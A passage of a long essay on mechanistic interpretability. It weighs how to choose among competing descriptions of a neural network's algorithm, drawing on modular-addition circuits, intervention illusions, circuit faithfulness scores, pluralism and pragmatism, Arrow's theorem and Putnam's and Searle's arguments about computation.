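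Only 34% of the one-layer networks and about 6% to 12% of the deeper ones passed the researchers' test for circular representations. The test was strict, since a component that mixed two regular waves counted against a network, so failing it doesn't prove that a network used an unrelated method. Still, the study looked like a clear counterexample to convergence, because networks trained on the same examples had apparently learned different algorithms.

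### Two algorithms or one?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) later found more agreement on the same task. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, they argue that Clock and Pizza are two versions of one procedure. It resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us find a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13.

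According to McCracken and colleagues, the networks do something similar with approximate groups. Each neuron responds to a wave with a particular frequency, so it is active for a group of answers close together at that frequency. Several frequencies give overlapping groups, and the right answer is the one that fits them all best. McCracken and colleagues compare Clock and Pizza to two programs that search a network of roads in the same order but store the list of places to visit differently.

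We should expect networks to agree more under coarser descriptions. Under the coarsest description, every network that adds correctly matches the same table of answers, so agreement is uninformative. The shared procedure is more informative because it implies a prediction that could have failed. The number of frequencies a network needs should grow only with the logarithm of the range of numbers, and McCracken and colleagues found this logarithmic growth in all three types of network they tested.

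Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, then challenged the distinction between Clock and Pizza. They grouped neurons by frequency and studied the shape that each group's activations formed over all inputs. In networks designed to produce Clock, Pizza, or plain addition of the two inputs' representations, the first layer formed a flat disc, the shape Pizza predicts. This was true even of the trained Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had released. Across 703 new networks, the Clock and Pizza designs gave nearly the same distribution of neurons. The researchers concluded that the Clock circuit is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

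A fourth design did differ. When a network received the two representations side by side instead of combined, its first layer formed a *torus*, the surface of a ring doughnut. The difference comes from how each neuron shifts the two waves it adds together. If it shifts both by the same amount, two quantities are enough to describe the whole group:

cos θₐ + cos θᵦ and sin θₐ + sin θᵦ,

where θₐ and θᵦ are the angles of the two numbers. These are the coordinates of the disc. If the shifts are independent, the group keeps all four cosines and sines separately, which gives the torus. Adding them in pairs turns the torus into the disc, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues suggest that networks learn either one universal shape or a simplified version of it.

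Whether the two networks count as having converged depends on what we want to know. The torus in one network's first layer records which number came first, and the disc in the other's does not. A description that includes the order of the numbers therefore fits only the first layer with the torus, while a description that mentions only the sum fits both networks.

The choice of variables can also make similar networks look different. Earlier researchers reported that networks trained on modular multiplication used all frequencies, while networks trained on modular addition used only a few. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this difference to the order in which the researchers listed the numbers. For example, if we keep only remainders after dividing by 7, we can write every number from 1 to 6 as a power of 3. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Multiplying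 the numbers means adding their exponents, so multiplication looks like addition if we list the numbers by exponent.

To find out whether two learners share a description, we first have to choose a level of detail and a way of matching their states to variables, but we had hoped that convergence between learners would settle those choices.

### Comparing networks without interpreting them

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) try to avoid part of this problem by testing whether two networks run the same algorithm without first specifying the algorithm. They start from the idea that two interpretations are equivalent if exactly the same networks implement them.

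For each network, they make variants by changing parts that lie outside its circuit for the task, since these changes should leave its algorithm alone. They then ask whether the network's representations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network, using linear maps to compare them. If both networks run the same algorithm, its own variant should be closer only about half the time. Their score, *congruity*, is

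1 − |s/n − 1|,

where n is the number of rounds and s counts how often a network was at least as close to its own variant, with one comparison for each network in every round. If the variants win half the comparisons, s equals n and the score is 1. If they always win, s is 2n and the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva first tested the measure on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two look for duplicates by counting. They built 100 networks for each algorithm. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average, while pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm scored 0.01, so the measure also picked up broad similarities between algorithms.

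They then compared language models on the Mary and John task. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 models use one circuit for it and Pythia models use another. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but only 0.13 between them. This agrees with the earlier studies, but models in the same family also share a design and training data, which could make their representations similar whatever algorithm they run. A better test would include two models from the same family that run different algorithms, or two from different families that run the same one. The hand-built networks provide some evidence of this kind, because their designs varied while the algorithm stayed fixed.

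The method still requires choosing a level of abstraction. Sun and Toneva fix one, along with a class of permitted alignment maps, and show that the notion of equivalence breaks down without a fixed level. Their theorems bound the difference between two interpretations using the difference between representations, but the upper bound becomes loose when many very different networks can implement the same interpretation. Similar representations therefore provide little support for a very general description.

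### Shared variables, different steps

The main objection to choosing by convergence is that learners can share concepts about their data without sharing an algorithm. Two language models may both represent "Mary" and "John" as similar kinds of word but use that information differently. The Clock and Pizza algorithms begin with numbers on the same circles and differ only in the steps that follow. If the later studies are right, trained networks share more of those steps than Zhong and colleagues thought. The evidence for this came from studying the steps, because the shared circles didn't show which steps followed.

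Agreement among learners gives us a reasonable first guess about an individual network, but evidence from that network can overturn it. In the bracket experiment by Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, similar networks learned different rules. If 90% of them had learned the nesting rule, that would be a good reason to test for nesting first, but nesting would still be the wrong description of a network that counted brackets.

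Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) make a related conjecture about human learners in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their *Principle of Explanatory Optimism* holds that people can understand the algorithms that generalising networks learn. They reason that the world follows regular patterns, training data inherit these patterns, and a network generalises to the extent that it has learned them. A network that generalises should therefore contain structure that a shorter description can capture.

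It is less certain that a short description will be understandable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a zip file is shorter than the original but doesn't generally help anyone understand it. They also acknowledge that networks often rely on concepts that are not obvious to people, and that some networks memorise answers or use collections of unreliable rules. They argue that mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed unless the principle is true, which makes the principle important but is not evidence for it.

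Even if the principle is true, we cannot use it to choose between M and M*, because people can easily understand both. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not use it that way. They judge an explanation by whether the intermediate states it predicts match the network's activations at each layer. This again requires deciding how to translate between the two.

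## The view that the choice depends on the purpose of the explanation

Every criterion so far requires a choice that the network does not determine, such as a language, a range of inputs or a level of detail. Some philosophers and interpretability researchers conclude that we should make these choices according to the purpose of the explanation. On their view, a description of a network can be best only for a given purpose.

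The philosopher Bas van Fraassen gave the best-known argument for this view in *The Scientific Image* (1980), where he treated an explanation as an answer to a why-question. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean why Adam ate it and Eve didn't, why he ate it instead of throwing it away, or why he ate an apple instead of a pear. Each question needs a different answer, and we can't tell from the facts about Adam which one someone is asking.

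The same is true of the hand-built network N. We can use the table of answers, the description M, and a finer description of the hidden units to answer different questions about N, but we can't determine from N alone which question to ask.

Angela Potochnik adds, in *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017), that a good explanation can contain deliberate falsehoods. The causes of most events are too complicated to describe in full, so scientists pick out the pattern they care about and simplify the rest. M describes N incorrectly for some large numbers, but someone who only wants to understand how N compares small whole numbers can ignore this error.

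Méloux and colleagues offer a pragmatic view as one response to the thousands of descriptions they found in small networks. On this view, an explanation is adequate if it helps us predict what a network will do, control it or make a decision, even if another explanation would do the same. They also suggest that we expect a single explanation partly because people dislike ambiguity and prefer one coherent story.

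On this view, a description can still be wrong. If the purpose is to predict what an edit to the network will do, we can make the edit and check whether the description predicted the result correctly.

### Pluralism, pragmatism and underdetermination

Three positions are easy to confuse here. *Pluralism* is the view that several descriptions are true. *Pragmatism* is the view that usefulness is the only standard for judging them. *Underdetermination* means that one description is true but we can't tell which from the evidence.

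Two versions of classical mechanics illustrate the difference. Take a weight of mass m on a spring of stiffness k. The Lagrangian version describes it by its position x and velocity v, and finds its path from the quantity

L = ½mv² − ½kx².

The Hamiltonian version uses position and momentum p, and finds the path from the total energy,

H = p²/2m + ½kx².

Both imply that the weight accelerates at −kx/m, so they predict the same motion. We can translate between them with p = mv.

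A pluralist can say that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics are both true and that the translation between them shows how they fit together. A pragmatist asks only which version makes a given problem easier. The Lagrangian is often convenient for a pendulum, and the Hamiltonian for a gas with many particles. Méloux and colleagues use the pair as an example of underdetermination, because the two versions posit different underlying entities and no experiment can distinguish them. Some philosophers, however, think only one version captures the real structure of a mechanical system. Jill North has argued for the Hamiltonian version and Erik Curiel for the Lagrangian.

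A pluralist need not be a pragmatist. Geiger and colleagues point out that "gradient descent", "Adam" (a form of gradient descent) and "Adam with a certain learning rate" can all describe the same training run. All three descriptions are true, whether or not anyone finds them useful. A sailor can navigate by treating the stars as points on a sphere that turns around the Earth. A pragmatist can accept that description for navigation, even though a pluralist has no reason to call it true.

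Disagreements about networks often look like underdetermination when no one has run the right experiment. For example, M and M* give the same outputs for every input, but swapping N's hidden units can distinguish them. The two versions of mechanics, by contrast, make the same predictions about every possible experiment. To show that a network's algorithm is underdetermined in this stronger sense, we would need rival descriptions that make the same predictions about every intervention, and a pluralist could then reply that they are one description in two notations.

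### Does waking a dormant pathway misdescribe a network?

Méloux and colleagues think stating what an explanation is for can resolve some disputes. Their example concerns *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which trains a rotation to find a variable in a network's activations. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that DAS can appear to find a variable where the network has none.

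A tiny network that copies a number x illustrates the problem. Its three hidden units have the values x, 0 and x, and the output multiplies these by 0, 2 and 1 and adds the results. The first unit is *disconnected*, because it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is *dormant*, because it could affect the output but is zero on every input. The output gets x only from the third unit.

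Suppose we treat the direction halfway between the first two units as a variable, and swap its value from a run on 5 into a run on 1. The hidden values start as 1, 0, 1. The swap adds 2 to each of the first two units, which gives 3, 2, 1, so the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This works for any pair of numbers, so the IIA is 1. But the swap works only by activating the second unit, which no real input does.

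In the conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) looked for the same effect in GPT-2 on the Mary and John task. They trained a direction to carry the position of the repeated name, in a feed-forward block that, according to earlier research, contributed little to the task. Swapping along this direction removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name, while swapping the whole block didn't reduce it at all. When they removed the disconnected part of the direction, the effect fell to 13.5%.

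Makelov and colleagues found similar directions even after replacing the block's weights with random ones. They argue that nearly every feed-forward block between two communicating parts of a model should contain such a direction, and that it would be surprising if all those blocks took part in the computation.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that the test for illusions also rejects the unit that does all the computation. The test removes the part of a direction that the output ignores, then checks whether the swap still succeeds. In the tiny network, the output ignores any change that adds 2 to the third unit and subtracts 1 from the second. A change to the third unit alone is partly a change of this kind, so the test removes that part. Swapping what remains from a run on input 5 into a run on input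 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

They also found the experimental evidence weak. In the feed-forward blocks, swaps changed the model's answer at most 4.2% of the time, although GPT-2 gets 91.6% of these sentences right. A model's preference for the right name can fall by half without changing its answer, for instance if that name's probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so it probably wouldn't have worked on other pairs.

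Wu and colleagues also described the tiny network by rotating the axes of its first two units by 45 degrees, so that one new coordinate contributes x to the output and the other contributes −x. The third unit still contributes x, so the network computes x − x + x and copies its input in two ways. Makelov and colleagues had considered this kind of description, but thought it unlikely that strong features would often cancel almost exactly. They admitted that the "true" explanation is hard to define, and that their verdict depends on treating the network's own components as its natural parts.

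Wu and colleagues take a pluralist view of the tiny network, while Makelov and colleagues think one description is better and that a successful swap can hide this. Méloux and colleagues interpret Wu and colleagues' reply pragmatically. In their summary, DAS explanations remain useful for prediction and control, and the dispute ends once everyone states their goals.

That summary goes further than the reply does. Wu and colleagues judge explanations partly by how well they let us control a model, but most of their objections are technical. When they discuss the tiny network, they assume that we want to understand how it computes, which was also the aim of Makelov and colleagues. Even given that goal, the two sides disagreed about the test, the evidence and the network's natural parts.

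The goal matters more in Makelov and colleagues' discussion of editing facts. An engineer who wants a model to output "Rome" as the location of the Eiffel Tower can reasonably use a dormant pathway, because an edit is supposed to change the model. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the model stored the fact in the edited layer. Dormant pathways may explain why other researchers had successfully edited facts in layers that didn't seem to store them.

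### Where the dispute stands

Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the original paper. The conference version suggests that the effect is strongest when a direction overfits a small dataset, which fits one of the complaints in the reply.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) tries to separate harmless swaps from misleading ones, whose unnatural activations trigger computations that never happen on real inputs. In the tiny network, swapping the third unit gives 1, 0, 5, which no input produces, but the only unit whose value doesn't match the others is one that nothing reads. Swapping along the contested direction gives 3, 2, 1, which activates the dormant unit. Checking for such computations seems a better way to tell the two swaps apart than removing whatever the output ignores. But the output is 5 in both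 cases, so the distinction still depends on counting the units as the network's parts.

This distinction is harder to apply to a real model. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that we don't know which interventions on a real network succeed for the right reason, so we have no known cases to check a test against.

The problem also extends beyond dormant pathways, since the parasite features that Sutter and colleagues found use directions that are already active on ordinary inputs. The researchers conclude that matching the network under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a description to be faithful.

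In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) ask how much of a swap's effect comes from the network and how much from the method that found the direction. They compare each learned direction with a swap of the whole state, which involves no training. To a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts change the output in the opposite direction. In the tiny network, when we swap from 5 into 1, the three parts of x − x + x change the output by 4, −4 and 4, for a total change of 4.

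A large effect is weak evidence that a direction carries the variable. In one small language model, a direction trained by DAS changed the answer to a film-review question three times as much as changing the entire input did. DAS normally rewards larger effects, and when Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the effect of changing the input, most of the excess disappeared. They found this in fourteen models at the last state before the output. Even the GPT-2 direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful had a larger effect than the whole state containing it.

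By late 2026, researchers on several sides agreed that a successful swap needs further support, but they still disagreed about whether particular swaps misrepresent the network.

### Reporting every description that passes

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a way to leave the purpose of an explanation open while requiring strong evidence for it. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found apparent responses in the salmon's brain because the analysis didn't correct for the number of comparisons. Interpretability methods can similarly find explanations in untrained networks. In one experiment, simple classifiers detected the sentiment of film reviews from every layer of the language model BERT more accurately than chance. But their accuracy wasn't significantly higher for any layer than it was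 for copies of BERT with random weights.

Under the proposal, researchers specify which questions they want to answer about a network, which kinds of description they will consider and how they will measure errors. They can make these choices to suit their purpose, but which descriptions then have the smallest average error is a matter of fact. If several tie, researchers should report all of them.

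The paper's worked example is a network that copies a bit X into two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Each candidate circuit keeps some of the units and sets the others to zero. The table compares each circuit's predictions with the full network's behavior.

| Circuit | Ordinary runs | A forced to 1 | B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither unit | wrong when X = 1 | wrong | wrong |
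| A only | right | right | wrong when X = 0 |
| B only | right | wrong when X = 0 | right |
| A and B | right | right | right |

If we test only ordinary runs, three circuits pass (A alone, B alone, and both together). Preferring the smallest leaves A alone and B alone, which are symmetric, so no preference that treats the units alike can choose between them. If we also test what happens when we force each unit to 1, only the circuit with both units passes.

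A description that answers one question wrongly still fails when we add more questions. So if at least one description answers every question correctly, adding questions can only shrink the set that passes. If our purpose requires predictions about hidden units, questions about those units also rule out the one-step table of N's answers, which makes no such predictions.

In this example, we knew which questions would separate the circuits. In a large network, two pathways may duplicate each other only on certain inputs, and according to the paper, finding the right interventions is an open problem. The full set of descriptions may also be too large to report usefully, as it would be for the XOR networks that Méloux and colleagues studied. A researcher might then have to report what the descriptions have in common instead of listing them.

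A researcher could also choose questions that favour a preferred description. The proposal doesn't prevent this, but it requires the researcher to disclose the choice. Accepting the proposal doesn't commit anyone to pragmatism, because someone who thinks a network really runs one particular algorithm still needs evidence that rules out the others.

### Useful for what?

We can't rank descriptions by usefulness until we say what we want to use them for. In the network with two copies of X, the circuit with A alone is enough to predict ordinary outputs and is simpler than the circuit with both A and B. But an engineer who wants to stop the network from outputting X needs the circuit with both units, because B would still produce that output after the engineer deleted A. Someone who only wants to predict ordinary outputs has no reason to prefer the circuit with A to the one with B, and a pragmatist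 can accept that tie.

A description can also be useful in every case we have tried but fail in a new one. Suppose further training of the tiny copying network halved the weight on its dormant unit. The network would still copy every number correctly, because that unit is always zero. But swapping along the contested direction from 5 into 1 would now give 3, while swapping the third unit would still give 5. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* describes a related danger, in which an intervention seems to have no effect in some contexts but changes the network's behaviour in others.

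A pragmatist can fairly reply that our purpose should have included the new cases, but we usually can't list those cases in advance. We therefore need some reason to expect a description to keep working on them, and the best reason is often that it correctly identifies what the network relies on.

Some purposes require knowing what information the model uses. Sutter and colleagues imagine adding to a language model one neuron that records the gender of a sentence's subject but has no outgoing connections, so the model's outputs stay the same. A "parasite feature" can still combine this neuron with a direction that controls the verb. Someone who wants to control the verb might find this feature useful, but an auditor who wants to know whether the model uses gender to choose the verb would get the wrong answer from it.

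The pragmatist can count the auditor's question as one more purpose. But a description serves that purpose only if it is right about what the model uses, so usefulness can't replace truth as the standard.

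## Whether the criteria pick the same description

If several criteria favour the same description, their agreement could be stronger evidence for it than any one of them alone. Wimsatt (1981) calls this "triangulating" in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*. In the early twentieth century, for example, Jean Perrin helped persuade sceptics that atoms exist by estimating Avogadro's number in about a dozen ways and getting similar answers.

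If five criteria each picked one of ten candidate descriptions independently and at random, all five would agree about once in 10,000 cases. The obvious explanation for regular agreement would therefore be that the criteria reflect something in the network. If they regularly disagree, the choice of description depends on which criterion we put first.

This argument works only if the criteria are independent, a condition that *Robustness and Independent Evidence* examines. Four criteria favour M over M* as a description of the hand-built network N: simple swaps of hidden units, the requirement that the network use every variable, the effect of training on inner weights, and the length of a proof. But all four favour M because N's later layers depend on the shapes only through the sum of the first two hidden units, so together they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

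### Many tests of the same circuits

In 2026, researchers put the same circuits through a long series of tests. They trained small networks to compute XOR and listed every circuit in them, numbering each one by the units it keeps. Like Méloux and colleagues, they found several that compute XOR perfectly. Size couldn't single out one of these, since two perfect circuits could have the same number of connections in different places.

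In a network trained on slightly noisy inputs, the two leading candidates were circuits 34 and 44.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| The four XOR inputs | both perfect |
| Noisy inputs | 34 agrees with the network more often |
| Unfamiliar inputs, such as 0 and 10 | no clear winner |
| Changing units inside the circuit, normal values | 34 slightly better |
| Changing units inside the circuit, extreme values | most circuits pass |
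| Changing units outside the circuit, normal values | both pass |
| Changing units outside the circuit, extreme values | all circuits fail |
| Transplanting the circuit between runs | several circuits perfect |
| Transplanting everything else between runs | 34 scores highest |

The last two rows are the counterfactual tests, which work like interchange interventions on a whole circuit or on everything outside it. The final row tests whether the rest of the network could restore or disrupt the answer.

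The criteria partly agree, since circuit 34 does best or ties on most of the tests. The noise result is less clear than it looks in the table, because on the input 0, 0 the raw output of circuit 44 seemed to follow the network's more closely than circuit 34's did. The researchers also acknowledge that the intervention tests all depend on the assumption that changing a unit in the circuit corresponds to changing the same unit in the full network.

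The ranking was less stable in a second network, trained with almost no noise. There, circuit 44 withstood noise better than circuit 47 but did worse on unfamiliar inputs. Some circuits did better than the full network under noise. The researchers suggest that training on only the four exact inputs left the network's behaviour on other inputs largely unconstrained, so a circuit's success on those other inputs is weak evidence of how the network computes XOR.

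The researchers had at first compared only the most fully connected version of each circuit, leaving open the question of how its units were connected. When they returned to the first network and tested different wirings of circuit 34, all the leading versions got the same scores, so the tests had identified a set of units but not the connections between them. The researchers concluded that they might need to study the weights as well as the activations.

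Similar measures can disagree more severely in a language model. *Comprehensiveness* measures how much a model's behaviour degrades without a circuit, and *sufficiency* measures how well the circuit works alone. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale applied each measure to 3,960 combinations of settings. The search failed to produce a usable circuit for 13 combinations under comprehensiveness and 3,083 under sufficiency.

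### When the better score goes to the worse circuit

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, measured how often two reasonable standards rank circuits of equal size in opposite orders. For the first, an ordinary faithfulness score, they replaced the signals outside a circuit and measured how closely the circuit's output probabilities matched the full model's. For the second, they tested the circuit's behaviour on 100 unseen prompts, usually by counting how often it gave the same answer as the full model, including when the model was wrong.

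One study took the circuits from four standard search methods and used signals from other prompts as replacements. On four tasks in pre-trained language models, the score gave the higher rank to the circuit that behaved worse in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method. On ten tasks from InterpBench, a benchmark of small models with specified algorithms, the range was 2.5% to 16.2%.

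Most of these reversals are small. In the pre-trained models, the higher-ranked circuit did worse by one or two percentage points on average, and we should expect some reversals between circuits that are nearly equal. But the gap can be large when zeros replace the missing signals. Geng and colleagues made rival circuits for a year-comparison task by editing a known one. The zero-based score ranked the worse circuit higher in 53.4% of pairs, and that circuit did worse by 25.5 points on average.

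Checking more scores didn't reliably identify the better circuit. Geng and colleagues made 15,948 comparisons between the circuits found in the pre-trained models, and in 1,354 of them, three different scores all rated the worse circuit higher. The scores came from the same runs with the same replaced signals, so they could all be wrong for the same reason.

Geng and colleagues think this often happens because the units in a circuit receive unusual inputs once everything around them changes. To test this, they selected 100 persistent reversals and restored some of the model's original signals outside the circuits. In 96 cases, the score then ranked the better circuit higher. They tried up to 50 sets of signals per case, which makes some success likely, but they counted a repair only if the same set also worked on new prompts.

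They still judge which circuit is better by its behaviour, and they acknowledge that a circuit can reproduce a model's answers without recovering the model's mechanism. The experiment therefore shows that two standards conflict, but not which one leads to the right algorithm.

### Three conflicts in one small network

The same kinds of disagreement arise in N, where we can see exactly what causes them.

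Suppose the objects are whole numbers from 0 to 200. M is then wrong about N's answer only when one pair differs by 200 and the other by 1. This happens for 1,600 of about 1.6 billion inputs, or roughly one in a million. On the ratio description, N treats two differences as alike unless one is more than 199 times the other. This description is never wrong, but it is longer, say by 20 bits.

If we test random inputs, we should expect M's first error after about a million tests. Recording which of a million tests went wrong takes about 20 bits, so M gives the shorter total description for roughly the first million tests, and the ratio description does after that. If we care only about accuracy, we should choose the ratio description as soon as we know about the error.

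The second conflict is between covering more inputs and covering more of the network's parts. M says nothing about the separate units in N's second hidden layer. When the objects are 0s and 1s, we can add these four units to M as switches:

- The first is on when only the shapes differ.
- The second is on when only the faces differ.
- The third is on whenever the shapes differ.
- The fourth is on whenever the faces differ.

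The answer is "no" if at least one of the first two switches is on and the last two don't have more switches on than the first two. This switch description correctly predicts the result of swapping any one or more of the four units, so it matches more of N than M does.

Now let the objects be numbers from 0 to 9. M still gives N's answer on all 10,000 inputs. But if the shapes differ by 3 and the faces by 1, the first unit has the value 2, so it is on when under the switch description it should be off. The description is wrong about one of the units on 6,960 of the 10,000 inputs. Replacing the switches with exact quantities would fix this, but it would also restore N's own formulas and give up the simplification.

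For the third conflict, suppose a network got N's weights through training and an engineer then cut the connections leaving its first two hidden units. Those units still encode whether the shapes match, but they no longer affect the output. The output is now 0.01q, where q is the difference between the faces, so the rule "compare the faces and ignore the shapes" fits all sixteen inputs made of 0s and 1s. M fits only eight, and its interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) for the shape comparison is 0.5.

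On the historical view, the two units still have the function of comparing the shapes, so M remains the description of what the network is supposed to do. An engineer who wants to repair the network needs M, and one who wants to predict its next answer needs the faces-only rule, so we can keep both descriptions. In the first two conflicts, however, we have to give up some of one virtue to get more of another.

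### Ways to combine the criteria

The historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn argued in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* that scientists can share a list of criteria and still reasonably choose different theories. One reason is that the criteria are imprecise. Copernicus's theory was simpler than Ptolemy's in that it needed one circle per planet, rather than two, to explain the planets' general motions, but calculating a planet's position took about as much work in either system.

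"Smallest circuit" is ambiguous too. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four notions of minimality. The weakest requires that the circuit contain some component whose removal breaks it. N's eight hidden units together pass this test, although two of them are unnecessary when the objects are 0s and 1s. The eight units fail the strongest test, which requires that no circuit with fewer components would work.

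Kuhn's other reason is that the criteria conflict, so we need a way to combine them. One option is a strict order, in which we use the second criterion only to break ties on the first. This assumes that no gain on a lower criterion can make up for any loss on a higher one. If accuracy comes first, we reject M for an error on one input in a million, however much shorter it is. If length comes first, M loses to "always answer yes", which is wrong for half of the sixteen original inputs. Measured scores also rarely tie exactly, so the lower criteria would seldom matter.

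A weighted sum allows trade-offs, but we have to decide how much each criterion counts against the others. Suppose we score a description by its accuracy minus w for every bit of length. M is 20 bits shorter than the ratio description, so it scores higher whenever w is more than about 0.00000005. If we measure length in bytes and forget to adjust w, length counts for only an eighth as much. Multiplying scores avoids this problem, because a change of units multiplies every description's score by the same factor. But it still assumes a rate at which percentage gains on one criterion make up for percentage losses on another.

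The two-part code has a better justification for how it trades description length against errors, since it measures both in bits. It is equivalent to a Bayesian calculation that multiplies a description's prior probability by the probability it gives to the data, if each extra bit of length halves the prior. Evidence from training or from other networks could also change the prior, but we'd have to decide by how much.

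The most cautious method is to discard a description only if some rival does better on every criterion. This requires no weights, but it assumes that the criteria are relevant and that we can tell which description does better on each. Suppose we use only length and IIA, with the simple matching of variables to N's hidden units. In the language that spells out every gate, M is shorter than M* and has a higher IIA, so we can discard M*. In the three-gate language, M* is 0.8 bits shorter, so it survives despite its IIA of 0.5 on the shape comparison. Adding criteria can't solve this, because doing better on any one of them is enough for a description to survive.

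Choosing the description that most criteria favor may not settle the matter. Suppose descriptions X, Y and Z rank in the order X, Y, Z on length, Y, Z, X on causal match, and Z, X, Y on stability. Then X beats Y on two of the three criteria, Y beats Z on two, and Z beats X on two, so there is no overall winner.

Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, shows that this is an instance of a general problem. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can meet four conditions that seem reasonable:

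1. It gives a consistent overall ranking, whatever the separate rankings are.
2. If every criterion ranks one option above another, so does the rule.
3. The order of two options depends only on how the criteria rank those two.
4. No single criterion always gets its way.

Arrow's result applies to rules that use only the order of the options. Okasha argues that we can avoid it when we know how much better one theory is than another and can compare these amounts across criteria, as in the Bayesian calculation. Many rules then become possible, and we again face Kuhn's problem of choosing between them. Stegenga (2015) denies that richer measurements let us avoid Arrow's result. *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading* (Boyer Kassem 2026) explores grading theories on each criterion instead of ranking them. For network descriptions, we would then have to decide how short a description must be to earn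 the same grade as an IIA of 0.9.

Arrow's first condition, that the rule must handle every conceivable ranking, may also be too demanding here, because choosing a language and a network fixes the length and IIA of M and M*. But a rule that works for these two descriptions could still fail for another network.

### Testing agreement with a built-in algorithm

When criteria agree on a description of an ordinary trained network, we can't check whether it is the right one. We can come closer to checking if someone has built the algorithm into the network. A tool called Tracr compiles programs into transformers, and InterpBench supplies models with specified circuits.

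A good experiment would use algorithms that give the same answers, such as M and the rule that counts the 1s. Researchers would build each algorithm into many networks of different designs and include other candidate descriptions, such as M*, as decoys. Separate teams would each apply one criterion, with settings fixed in advance and without knowing which algorithm each network contained.

We want to know how often the criteria agree and how often the description they agree on is the one the network was built to implement. If they pick M even in networks built to count, their agreement reflects a shared bias toward M. Two criteria that are each right in 80% of networks, with independent errors, should both be wrong in about 4%. If both are wrong in 15%, they probably share a weakness, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

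Some criteria would be hard to test fairly. The historical criterion can't be applied to a compiled network, which has no training history. The networks in InterpBench are trained, but their training used interchange interventions to make them follow the specified algorithm, which gives intervention tests an advantage.

Even when an algorithm is built into a network, it doesn't fully determine which description is correct. For one InterpBench task, the benchmark's own graph corresponds to 30 connections, but Geng and colleagues needed 587 to reproduce the specified computation in their testing program. Either circuit could be counted as the right one. The intended algorithm may also leave out part of what the network does. For example, N was built to run M, but the ratio description is more accurate for large numbers.

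Success on built-in algorithms might not carry over to ordinary networks. When Geng and colleagues pooled the four search methods, the worse circuit had the better faithfulness score in 8.7% of pairs on InterpBench and 18.0% in the pre-trained models. The tasks and models also differed in other ways, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the built-in algorithms, but it is still a reason to expect the criteria to agree less often in ordinary networks.

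## Whether a privileged description is a fact about the network

Even if every criterion favoured M, that might be because of how the hand-built network N works, or only because of how people like to describe things. To help tell these apart, we can ask whether M would still be the favoured description if nobody were describing N, and whether anything else in the world could depend on its being favoured.

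A description can be true of N without being privileged. A *privileged* description would be one that some fact about N distinguishes from all the other true ones. Suppose N is running on shapes that differ, and a fault sets its first two hidden units to the values they have when the shapes match. N's answer changes just as M predicts, whether or not anyone has ever thought of M. But the rotated version of M*, in which D1 is the difference between those two units, also fits N, and so does the full list of N's weights.

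### Reading a program into a wall

Philosophers have argued for decades about a more basic version of this problem, mostly about brains and ordinary computers. Hilary Putnam claimed in 1988 that every ordinary physical system, even a rock, runs every program of a simple kind that takes no input. *The Multiple-Computations Theorem and the Physics of Singling Out a Computation* (Hemmo and Shenker, 2022) illustrates the argument with a system that passes through eight different states, one each minute from 12:00 to 12:07. If we label the states alternately 1 and 0, the system produces 10101010. If we label the first four 1 and the last four 0, the same process produces 11110000. Since no state repeats, we can get any sequence of eight bits by choosing the labels.

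Searle, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of molecule movements in it matched the program's structure. His deeper point was that 0s and 1s, unlike mass, are not physical features. Trained pigeons could in principle make up a computer, because we can treat their pecks as symbols, but they could not make up a carburettor, which has to produce a particular physical effect. Searle accepted that a stricter definition of computation would probably exclude the wall, but he thought a physical state would still count as a 0 or a 1 only if someone interpreted it that way.

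The gate that computes either AND or OR suggests that Searle is right about labels. But Fresco and colleagues point out that before labelling, we have to list which physical inputs lead to which physical outputs. This list is not arbitrary, because it is a scientific hypothesis that measurements can refute. Some functions also stay the same when we swap the labels. NOT turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1, so exchanging the two symbols gives NOT again.

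Most of what we learn about N from M doesn't depend on labels either. For example, we can replace the values of the first two hidden units with their values from another input, and whether the answer changes will be the same whichever answer we call "yes".

### What the wall would have done

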